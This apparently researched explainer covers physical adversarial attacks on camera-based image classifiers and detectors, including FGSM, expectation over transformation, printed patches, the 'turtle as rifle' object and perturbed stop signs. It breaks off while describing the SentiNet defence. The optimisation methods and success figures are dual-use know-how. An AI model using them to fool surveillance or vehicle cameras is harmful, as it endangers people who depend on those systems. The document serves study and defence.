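# Adversarial attacks that make a live camera misidentify a physical object

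## How a camera feed becomes a label, and where an attacker can change it

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster", and gives a confidence for each label. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model output a wrong label. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and unlike ordinary glare or blur, it is computed to cause the error. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces such attacks back to linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found that the gradient calculations used to train a model can also be used to find inputs it misclassifies.

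Much of the research since then has altered image files, but an attacker who wants a live camera to mislabel a physical object often cannot touch the file. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) distinguish digital attackers, who edit the pixels, from physical attackers, who control only the camera's surroundings. In the best-known physical case, from 2017, a printed patch beside a banana on a table made a classifier output "toaster". Any such pattern changes a good deal between the tabletop and the model, and it has to work despite those changes.

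### From the banana to the pixels

The capture chain is everything between the scene and the model's input. A lamp illuminates a banana, the peel reflects some wavelengths more strongly than others, and the lens focuses the reflected light on the sensor, so the image depends on both the lamp and the peel. The image of a printed pattern also depends on the ink, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists this colour error among the losses that separate physical attacks from digital ones, together with shadow, rotation and changes of brightness.

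The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each behind a single red, green or blue filter. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, notes that two thirds of the colour values in a frame are therefore interpolated. The measured third contains shot noise, because photons arrive irregularly, and read noise from the electronics. *ISPCloak* (2026) models the two separately because only shot noise varies with the signal. Phone sensors are small and collect little light, so the camera amplifies both the signal and the noise.

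Exposure determines how much light the sensor collects. If it is too long, bright areas saturate and any pattern in them disappears. White balance then corrects for the colour of the lamp. The ISP estimates that colour, commonly from the frame itself, and divides each colour channel by the estimate. A large orange patch could in principle shift the estimate and so change the colour of everything else in view. Tone mapping reduces the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per value to 8 to 10. Most modern ISPs do this locally, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017), so a pixel's final value depends partly on the brightness around it. Noise reduction removes some fine detail, and compression (JPEG for a still photograph, a video codec for a stream) removes more.

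Resizing comes last. For VGG16, a 2014 classifier, the machine-learning library PyTorch specifies shrinking the image to 256 pixels, cropping to the central 224×224, rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, and normalising them. If the shorter side of a 1920×1080 frame shrinks to 256, each pixel of the model's input covers about 18 camera pixels. The crop then removes about half the width, so a patch at the far left or right of the frame never reaches the model.

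Camera processing often protects the classifier by washing out fine patterns, but Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that it can also introduce or amplify an adversarial pattern. They trained a neural network to imitate a closed commercial image signal processor (ISP), which gave them gradients that the chip itself does not provide. They then searched for a perturbation that would push one camera's output to a chosen wrong label while leaving another camera's output unchanged. Both cameras fed the same classifier. The attack on a specific ISP, which changed the raw sensor data, succeeded 92% of the time, and the attack on a specific lens succeeded 90% of the time. A success rate measured with one camera may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another. Some recent attacks on physical scenes account for this by simulating the ISP while optimising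 the pattern.

The effect of an adversarial pattern also depends on whether it is added before or after compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-18, a standard network, on small photographs in 100 classes. The attack cut accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%, and JPEG compression afterwards raised it to 45.86%. When they compressed the images before attacking, accuracy fell to 8.46%. That figure probably overstates the effect of compressing first, because in their comparison at one fixed perturbation size, accuracy was 22.8% without prior compression and 19.5% with it. The recovery to 45.86% is more relevant to a physical pattern, because the camera captures the pattern before the image is compressed.

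### From pixels to a label

The model now has 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one score for every label, and VGG16 has 1,000 labels. A function known as softmax converts the scores z into confidences p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves every confidence unchanged. In a model with only two labels, if "banana" leads "toaster" by 3.5, its confidence is exp(3.5) / (exp(3.5) + 1), or about 97%. For the model to output "toaster" at 99%, "toaster" must lead by about 4.6, so the attacker has to move the difference by about 3.5 + 4.6 = 8.1.

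Less than half of that swing is enough to change the label. Once the difference passes zero, "toaster" becomes the top label at slightly over 50%, and the remaining 4.6 only raises its confidence. Evans and colleagues call the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival the classification margin, which is negative when the classifier makes an error. With 1,000 labels, high confidence requires a larger lead because the other labels also take a share of the total. To reach 99%, "toaster" then needs a lead over the runner-up of between 4.6, if all the other labels score very low, and 11.5, if all 999 rivals tie.

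### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard account of how a change that a person might not notice could cause a swing as large as 8.1. Suppose that the lead of "toaster" over "banana" were a linear score, meaning that the model multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose also that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving one input by 0.004, roughly one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file, changes the score by only 0.00004. But if the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, all the changes push the score in the same direction, and it shifts by 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6.

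Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is 388 × 0.00004, or about 0.016. Choosing the signs well makes the shift nearly 400 times larger, which explains how a classifier can tolerate sensor noise and still fail under a perturbation no stronger than that noise. In this toy model, changing each input by less than 1.5 brightness steps, with well-chosen signs, produces the full swing of 8.1.

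A real network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, which gives the direction in which each input would raise the model's error. Their fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same small amount ε in that direction:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the input)

One such step made a network mislabel 87% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The step size ε was 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

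The same arithmetic suggests why a printed patch can work. A patch that fills a tenth of the model's input controls about 15,000 numbers. To shift the score by 8.1, it must change each number by about 0.054, or 14 brightness steps. A change that large is plainly visible, but a printer can produce it and a camera can record it. Noise and compression would hide a one-step change across the whole scene.

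*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how well the linear account describes real networks by computing exactly where a network's response bends along a line through an input. The response bent markedly even close to the image, and it bent more often in the fast-gradient direction than in a random one, contrary to the assumption behind the linear account. This seems a valid objection to the claim that networks are locally linear. It weakens the point about accumulation less, since a response can bend many times and still rise overall.

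The evidence that the number of inputs matters has held up better. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images) at several resolutions. They measured the smallest distortion, as mean squared error, that fooled the model on 90% of images. From 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, this distortion fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, even for the most resistant model at each size. Their measurements weaken a popular geometric explanation for the trend, because real images cluster far more tightly than the theorems behind it assume. The study leaves open whether geometry or network design is responsible.

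Researchers still don't agree on why small perturbations can change a model's label. One influential idea is that models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well in clean images but that a small perturbation can destroy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others. In toy models, they could change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that training for robustness alters superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two ideas. It proposes that robustness training removes non-robust features, leaving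 the network with fewer features to represent and less need for superposition.

### Kinds of attack and the count of successes

A targeted attack tries to make the model output one chosen wrong label, such as "toaster" for the banana, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks generally need a stronger perturbation, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the extra distortion shrinks as images get larger.

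In a white-box attack the attacker can compute with the model's internals, including its gradients. In a black-box attack they cannot, and must learn what they can from the outputs. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. That is cheap for image files, but slow for somebody who has to print each trial and hold it up to a camera. The usual way around the problem is transfer, the success of a perturbation, computed on one model, against a different model. The attacker builds the pattern on a substitute whose internals are available and hopes that it carries over. (The vocabulary is not quite settled. Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks "grey-box", a term NIST reserves for attackers with partial knowledge.)

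For video, the basic measure is the frame-level success rate, the share of frames in which the attack produces the intended error. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so if the model outputs "toaster" in 270 of them, the rate is 90%. The rate doesn't show how the other 30 frames are distributed. If they are consecutive, the viewer sees the correct label, "banana", for a full second, but if they are scattered, software that averages over time may remove them. The rate also depends on which frames are counted. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, working with still images, excluded those that the model had mislabelled before the attack. A video test without a similar rule would count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

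### Two meanings of "real-time"

Descriptions of these attacks often use "real-time" for two different things. Usually, the attacker prepares a fixed pattern in advance, which then works on a live feed. Wang and colleagues describe the normal procedure as computing the pattern, printing it and deploying it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys and Van Ranst, 2019), a person holds a printed patch in front of a video camera, and an object detector (a model that finds several objects in an image and gives each a box and a label) fails to find the person. The detector runs live, but the attacker computes nothing during the filming. Because one pattern must work at every distance and angle and in all the lighting conditions in which it will be filmed, attackers often optimise it over many simulated conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation.

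In the stricter sense, the attacker computes a new pattern as each frame arrives, which at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation and might fit, depending on the hardware. The stronger iterative attacks that researchers use to find minimal perturbations may take too long. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 5,000 steps per image. The attacker also needs a way to read the feed and show the model each new pattern in time, which rules out printing it on paper.

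*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova and Shumitskaya, 2026) falls between the two. It shows a patch on a smartphone to a face-recognition camera, and participants adjust the pattern while they watch its effect. The pattern changes live, but only as fast as the participants can adjust it.

### Five points of entry

An attacker can interfere with the feed at five main places, and the access they require differs more than the underlying mathematics.

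- The object or scene: the attacker sticks a printed pattern on the object or puts it nearby. This takes a moment's access to the place and none to the camera. Wang and colleagues note that a flat patch fits curved objects badly and works only from certain views.
- The illumination: a projector, laser or lamp changes how the object looks. The attacker needs a line of sight and suitable equipment but never has to touch the object. Daylight or room light can weaken the effect.
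- A screen: a phone, tablet or monitor in the camera's view displays the pattern. The device has to be in the scene, like a print, but the attacker can change the pattern after putting it there.
- The lens: a translucent sticker or a scratch alters the light on its way in. This requires physical access to the camera and none to the object. The scratch in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) also depends on the scene, because it produces its streak only when a bright, compact light shines through the damage.
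- The video data: the attacker changes the numbers after the sensor has recorded them. This requires a foothold in the camera's software, the network link or the computer that runs the model. It avoids printing and lighting altogether, and a change made after compression and resizing can be as small as the linear calculation allows.

An attacker can also interfere with the camera's electronics. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers injected signals into image sensors, with success rates of up to 99% against four common models. Others used sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and succeeded in up to 46.2% of attempts.

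## Printed images in front of a phone camera, and the dispute about moving cameras, 2016 to 2017

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small perturbations computed for image files would still fool a classifier after the images were printed and photographed. Their white-box attack targeted Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They did not adapt the images for the camera, so their results are a lower bound on what a more careful attacker could have achieved.

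### Photographs of printed pages

They compared three ways of computing the perturbation. All three limited the change in any colour value to ε steps on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε between 2 and 16. At ε = 16, the change looks like slight noise.

- The fast method is the single-step fast gradient sign method.
- The basic iterative method takes many steps of one brightness level each, recomputes the gradient every time, and clips any value that strays beyond ε. At ε = 16 it takes 20 steps.
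- The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the label that the model considers least likely for that image, so that a dog might become an aeroplane.

The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest on image files. At ε = 16, the model correctly labelled only 1% of images altered by this method, compared with 28.4% for the basic iterative method and 36.3% for the fast method.

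Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and perturbed images in pairs on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. Software located the codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each image. This removed most of the effect of tilt and framing, but the errors introduced by the printer, lens and sensor remained.

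They defined a destruction rate to measure how often photography undid an attack. It is the share of images, among those the model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, that the model labelled correctly again after they were photographed. The table instead shows the share of attacks that still worked. Each test started with 102 images, either selected at random or chosen because the digital attack had already succeeded on them with at least 80% confidence.

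| Method | ε | Survived, random images | Survived, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Fast | 2 | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 17.9% | 6.9% |

The method that worked best on digital files therefore worked worst on printed images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods rely on finer adjustments, which the camera is more likely to destroy. The results for the preselected images support this, since iterative attacks that fooled the classifier confidently in digital form were less likely to survive being printed and photographed. Tests with simulated distortions also support it. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression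 could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

Survival rates alone overstate the effect of the weaker attacks, because the model also mislabels some photographs of clean prints. For randomly selected images at ε = 16, it mislabelled 63.6% of the photographs of prints altered by the fast method, compared with 20.2% of the photographs of the matching clean prints. For the least-likely-class method, the figures were 40.0% and 28.9%, so the perturbation added only about 11 percentage points. The experiment counted any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't show that the model would assign the label the attacker had chosen.

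For a black-box demonstration, they pointed a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that classifies what the camera sees, at some of the prints. The app used a different model from the one they had attacked. It recognised a clean print of a washing machine as "washer" but mislabelled the perturbed prints. This showed that the attack could transfer to another model through a live camera, but they reported no success rate.

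### The case for the moving camera

The phone had photographed each page from nearly straight ahead. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a moving car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles. The camera's resolution is fixed, so the sign covers more pixels as the car approaches, and the pattern that reaches the model keeps changing. A perturbation might work at one distance and fail at the others. The car can also take a majority vote over recent frames, so it doesn't need to classify every frame correctly. If the perturbation is too blurred to work from far away, the first frames in the vote will be correct.

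To test this, they computed perturbations against YOLO, a widely used object detector, and printed the signs on A4 paper. They allowed the fast method changes of up to 51 brightness steps because they wanted to show that even a strong attack would fail. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those perturbed with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

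They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running the detector on live video at two frames per second. In the one clear error they reported, YOLO mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. In the lab, a perturbed sign was detected as a "toilet" from one camera angle at about 20 centimetres, but not from the other angles.

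One of Lu and colleagues' results fits their theory but weakens their reassurance. With perturbations computed on a road-sign classifier by the fast method, detection fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while detection of clean signs fell from 67% to 30%. They attributed this to a coarser pattern, which a camera picks up better from further away. Each pattern still worked best at a particular distance, but an attacker could apparently choose one that worked best from far away, and then the vote across frames would not start with correct ones.

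The negative results have weaknesses too. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had little room to make detection worse. The researchers thought their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it spent much of its effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. The most serious weakness is that they optimised each image for a single view. They recognised this, and asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under many or most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, such attacks might be only a curiosity.

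Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave a deeper reason for doubt a few months later in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can make errors on only a small part of the space of possible images. For one pattern to work at every distance and from every angle, these errors would have to be continuous across changes in two viewing angles and in scale. It was unclear why a network's errors would have this structure. One possible explanation, which they considered unproven, is that training on many views of each object teaches the network to respond alike to all of them, and that this makes its errors consistent across views too.

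### Optimising for the average view

The AI company OpenAI published the first reply about a week after the July paper. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had perturbed a photograph of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 changed the label back to "tabby cat". He also produced cat images that kept the wrong label through random changes of scale, rotation, position and noise. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) describes the method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in full.

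Let x be the original image, x′ the perturbed one, and y the label that the attacker wants. An ordinary targeted attack solves this problem:

maximise log P(y | x′), with no value in x′ more than ε away from x

P(y | x′) is the model's confidence in y. Its logarithm is 0 when that confidence is 1 and falls without limit as the confidence approaches 0.

The model behind a camera never receives x′ itself. It receives t(x′), where t is a transformation such as a 10-degree rotation with a slight loss of brightness. An attacker who knew t in advance could maximise log P(y | t(x′)) instead. In practice the attacker knows at best a range of likely transformations, so EOT describes that range as a probability distribution T and maximises the average:

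maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] for t drawn from T, within the same limit ε

The symbol E stands for the expectation, the average over all transformations weighted by how likely each one is. There are infinitely many possible rotations, so nobody can compute this average directly, but the attacker only needs its gradient. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[log P(y | t(x′))] = E[∇log P(y | t(x′))]

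The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a small random sample. At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, computes the gradient through each, averages the gradients, moves x′ a little in the direction of the average, and clips it to the limit. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise largely cancels over hundreds of steps.

In Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, the sample is ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, and after 300 steps the classifier labels an image of a cat "guacamole" across that whole range. An image made with an ordinary version of the attack lost that label when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees. The comparison is not quite equal, because he allowed each value in the robust image to change four times as much. Some later work uses fewer samples. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, uses four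 per step because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

An invented example shows why tuning to the average produces a different pattern. Suppose a model has only two labels, "banana" and "toaster", and a camera sees the banana from five equally likely angles. The attacker tunes pattern A to the straight-on view and pattern B to all five. The table gives the model's confidence in "toaster".

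| Pattern | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° | Average confidence | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tuned to one view | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.24 | −2.77 |
| B, tuned to five views | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

Pattern A works better from straight ahead, so an ordinary attack would select it, but it produces "toaster" from only one of the five angles, while Pattern B does so from all five. The logarithm also directs the search towards the views that still fail, because a small increase in the "toaster" score raises the log confidence by (1 − confidence) times that increase. A view with a confidence of 0.01 therefore has a weight of 0.99 in the gradient, while a view at 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01.

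Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a classifier label a cat image "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5×. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. When they optimised for exactly 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×, the image worked at those five sizes but failed at others in between, so five fixed views would not be enough in practice. Optimising over sizes sampled at random from the whole range produced an image that worked throughout. They also printed their images and filmed them with a phone from several distances and angles. The wrong labels persisted, but they did not report how often.

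### A turtle and a baseball

Tests with flat prints had not shown what would happen when a camera moved all the way around an object. The expanded version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok (2018), applied EOT to 3D-printed objects. Here x is the texture, the flat image that wraps around the object's surface, and t renders the textured object as a camera would see it. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture values plus a contribution from the background, so gradients with respect to the texture are easy to compute.

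They also replaced the fixed limit ε with a penalty on visible change:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

The weight λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes changes in appearance. Because the distance compares the two renderings, a change to the texture is penalized only as much as it shows in the simulated views.

For the physical objects, the simulation included every rotation, brightness from half to double, and separate errors of up to 30% in each colour channel. The colour range had to be wide because the 3D printer reproduced colours poorly. The simulation also varied the background colour and the noise.

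Researchers printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso". They photographed each object from 100 viewpoints by walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

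Many of the misses were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), stated that the classifier called the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", but it did so in 82 of 100 photographs.

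At these rates, majority voting helps the attacker. If five frames were independent and each had an 82% chance of being classified as "rifle", at least three would be about 96% of the time. For the baseball, the figure is about 67%, also higher than the rate for a single frame. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the exact numbers would differ, but voting protects the correct label only when the attack fails in most frames.

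### From classifiers to detectors

Lu and colleagues did not accept that this answered their point about cars, because a car needs a detector, which has to find a sign before it can label it. Evtimov and colleagues had meanwhile made stop signs that fooled a classifier. In their October paper, Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. This was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time, because Evtimov's team had cropped each frame closely to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so an adversarial pattern also has to work when its position in the box shifts.

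The evidence changed within about two months. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that stickers designed to fool YOLO itself made it miss a real stop sign in almost every frame until the camera was 3 to 4 feet away. To design the stickers, the researchers had to simulate a wider range of conditions than for a classifier. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that, outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5% when it had stickers on it. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames, although it had not been tuned on that detector.

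By then the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had built such a sign themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they minimised the average stop-sign score over frames from real videos, much as EOT averages over simulated views. All three of their patterns worked when inserted digitally into video. When printed, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, the most conspicuous, worked better, though they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind it had helped. They concluded that physical attacks on detectors were possible but needed large, visible changes.

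Camera movement alone therefore does not prevent these attacks. Lu and colleagues were right that perturbations made for one view tend to fail from others, but they mistakenly expected this to hold even when attackers planned for movement. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls EOT the standard pipeline for physical attacks, and EOT was also used to make the printed patch that caused a classifier to label a banana as a toaster.

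### Outside the simulated range

EOT gives no guarantee for conditions the attacker left out of the distribution, as the turtle paper states. For the turtle, the simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Lu and colleagues had varied theirs by a factor of three, and in their December paper they described the turtle as fooling classifiers from "a roughly fixed distance". The cat images covered a fivefold zoom, but they were flat. No experiment in the exchange combined a large change of distance with a full range of angles. The turtle was also a white-box attack on one classifier. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) reported success with 3D-printed objects against several classifiers the attacker could not inspect.

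In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed fixed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moved a virtual camera around them. Patches made without EOT worked almost only near the original view. Most of EOT's benefit came from simulating changes in angle, position and size, while simulating blur, noise and compression alone gave almost none. Widening the range of transformations helped up to a point, after which the gains became inconsistent.

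They also tested the common shortcut of warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into a photograph. For cameras less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off to the side, the shortcut predicted that the attack would succeed 59.85% of the time, but printed patches on real objects succeeded 0.19% of the time. Between one and three metres, at similar angles, the shortcut predicted 55.60% and the real rate was 66.89%. An attacker who optimises a patch using only flat warps may therefore be preparing it for views that no real camera will record.

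A pattern can also have a good average and still fail from some angles. In the banana example, a pattern with a confidence of 0.95 from four angles and 0.30 from the fifth would have an average log of −0.28. EOT would rank it above pattern B, although the model would still output "banana" from the fifth angle. In *R-PGA*, a study of adversarial paint schemes for vehicles, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this as one of two basic weaknesses of EOT, along with the gap between simulated and real conditions. Their method searches for the combinations of angle, distance and lighting at which the pattern performs worst, and concentrates the optimisation on those.

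## The printed patch that turned a banana into a toaster, 2017 to 2019

Athalye's team had to manufacture the turtle to make a classifier label it a rifle. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), all at Google, left the object unchanged and put a sticker beside it. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image, usually conspicuous, that an attacker can print or display in the scene. They designed theirs as a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images without recomputation. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what scene the camera will capture, and anyone can download, print and use the pattern.

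### One pattern for any scene

The perturbations in the previous section made small changes to existing pixels. A patch replaces the pixels it covers, and its colours can take any value that an image can hold. Brown and colleagues describe the replacement with an operator, A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x an image, l a location and t a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator first applies t to the patch and then pastes the result onto x at l. At every pixel this amounts to

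A(p, x, l, t) = m × (transformed patch) + (1 − m) × x

where m is 1 inside the patch's outline and 0 outside it. The rest of the scene keeps its original values.

If y is the label the attacker wants, here "toaster", the attacker looks for the patch p that achieves this:

maximise E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))] for x drawn from X, l from L and t from T

X is a set of training images, L a range of positions and T a range of transformations. This is EOT with an extra average over images, which makes the patch universal. If x were always the same photograph of a banana, the search could produce a pattern that worked only with that banana and that tabletop. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that patches computed for a single image fooled ResNet-50, a common classifier, on only 8.1% of other images, even when the patches covered a quarter of the picture.

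At each training step, Brown and colleagues' published code pastes the patch onto each image in a batch at a random position and size, tilted by up to 22.5 degrees either way. It then computes the gradient of the error with respect to the patch and adjusts only the patch. The main patch had to work on five ImageNet classifiers at once: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the code's recorded output, training on all five took 1,000 steps and 63 minutes.

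### How large the patch has to be

Brown and colleagues compared three attacks. In the first, they trained and tested a patch on a single model. In the second, they trained a patch on all five models and averaged its success over the same five. In the third, the black-box attack, they trained a patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen images, placing the patch at a random position in each, and counted how often the model output "toaster".

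Larger patches worked better, and all three attacks did far better than the photograph of a real toaster. The recorded output of their code includes a few small trials in which the patch covered about 20% of the image. A patch made for Xception produced "toaster" on 15 of 16 images, and a patch trained on the other four models did so on 14 of 16 when they tested it on VGG19. The photograph did so on 1 of 16. These trials probably overstate the patches' success rate, because the public version of the code draws its training and test images from the same small collection.

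Two other teams have since measured the effect on larger samples. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) pasted the original toaster patch onto 400 ImageNet photographs, covering about 25% of each. One patch fooled VGG16 on 338 of them (84.5%), and two patches at once fooled it on 369. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the method with ten target labels, one of which was "banana". Their patches were 50 pixels square, about 5% of the image, and were trained on three older or smaller networks. On 5,000 test images, AlexNet output the target label 25.6% of the time, ResNet-18 43.1% and SqueezeNet 61.0%. The rate was much lower for networks not used in training, at 10.6% for Inception v3, 9.0% for GoogLeNet and 1.7% for MobileNet.

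The two tests used different models and patches, so size alone may not explain the gap between 84.5% and these lower rates. Size is still a serious constraint with a real camera. A round sticker 10 centimetres across covers about 20% of a square image when the camera is close enough that its view is 20 centimetres wide, but only about 0.2% when the view is 2 metres wide.

A patch this large is easy for a person to notice, so Brown and colleagues also tried disguising it. They penalized differences from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. In digital tests, the disguised patches kept much of their effect. The researchers also doubted that attackers would always need a disguise, because many systems run with nobody checking each image, and a person who saw the sticker might take it for art.

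### The banana on the table

For the physical test, the researchers printed the patch on a standard colour printer and photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also released a video of the test, but did not report how often the printed patch worked.

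The test was white-box, since VGG16 was one of the five models on which they had trained the patch. They also advised anyone printing the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, probably because they had trained it only on rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. An attacker could train a patch on all rotations, though it might be less effective.

The researchers' only physical test on a model they had not used to train the patch was much less successful. They pointed Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones, at the printed patch. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. They suggested that printing might partly explain the weaker result, because they had not optimised the patch for colours that a printer reproduces well.

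Balis and Singh (2021), in *A Minimalist PyTorch Physical Adversarial Patch Attack*, later addressed this omission. During training, they randomly varied the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of the whole image after pasting in the patch. Their printed patch made VGG16 output "king penguin" on a live webcam feed. They reported no success rate. They also attacked a model whose internals they could access, so their result confirms that the method works on live video, but not that it works on an unknown model.

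### Every frame of a video

The best measurement on video comes from Chou and colleagues. They filmed a banana alone and then beside a printed toaster patch, in various positions and orientations. VGG16 gave the right label on all 610 frames without the patch and was wrong on all 541 frames with it, so a vote across frames would not have corrected the error. But the test used one banana, one known model and near-identical neighbouring frames, which makes it closer to a single very convincing demonstration than to 541 separate successes. On varied photographs, the same team had found a success rate of 84.5%.

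They made the video to test a defence, SentiNet, which looks for the part of the image that decides the label and checks whether that part also takes over other images. It works in five steps:

1. VGG16 labels the whole frame, for example "toaster". The program then divides the frame into candidate regions, has VGG16 label each one separately, and keeps the two most confident labels other than "toaster". With luck, one of them is "banana".
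2. A technique called Grad-CAM locates the evidence for "toaster". Near its output, the network holds a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image it has found each learned pattern. Grad-CAM multiplies each map Aₖ by αₖ, the average gradient of the "toaster" score with respect to that map, and adds up the results. It sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). SentiNet keeps every area above 15% of the maximum.
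3. The program makes the same kind of map for the other two labels and subtracts them. What remains supports "toaster" but not "banana", and should be mostly patch.
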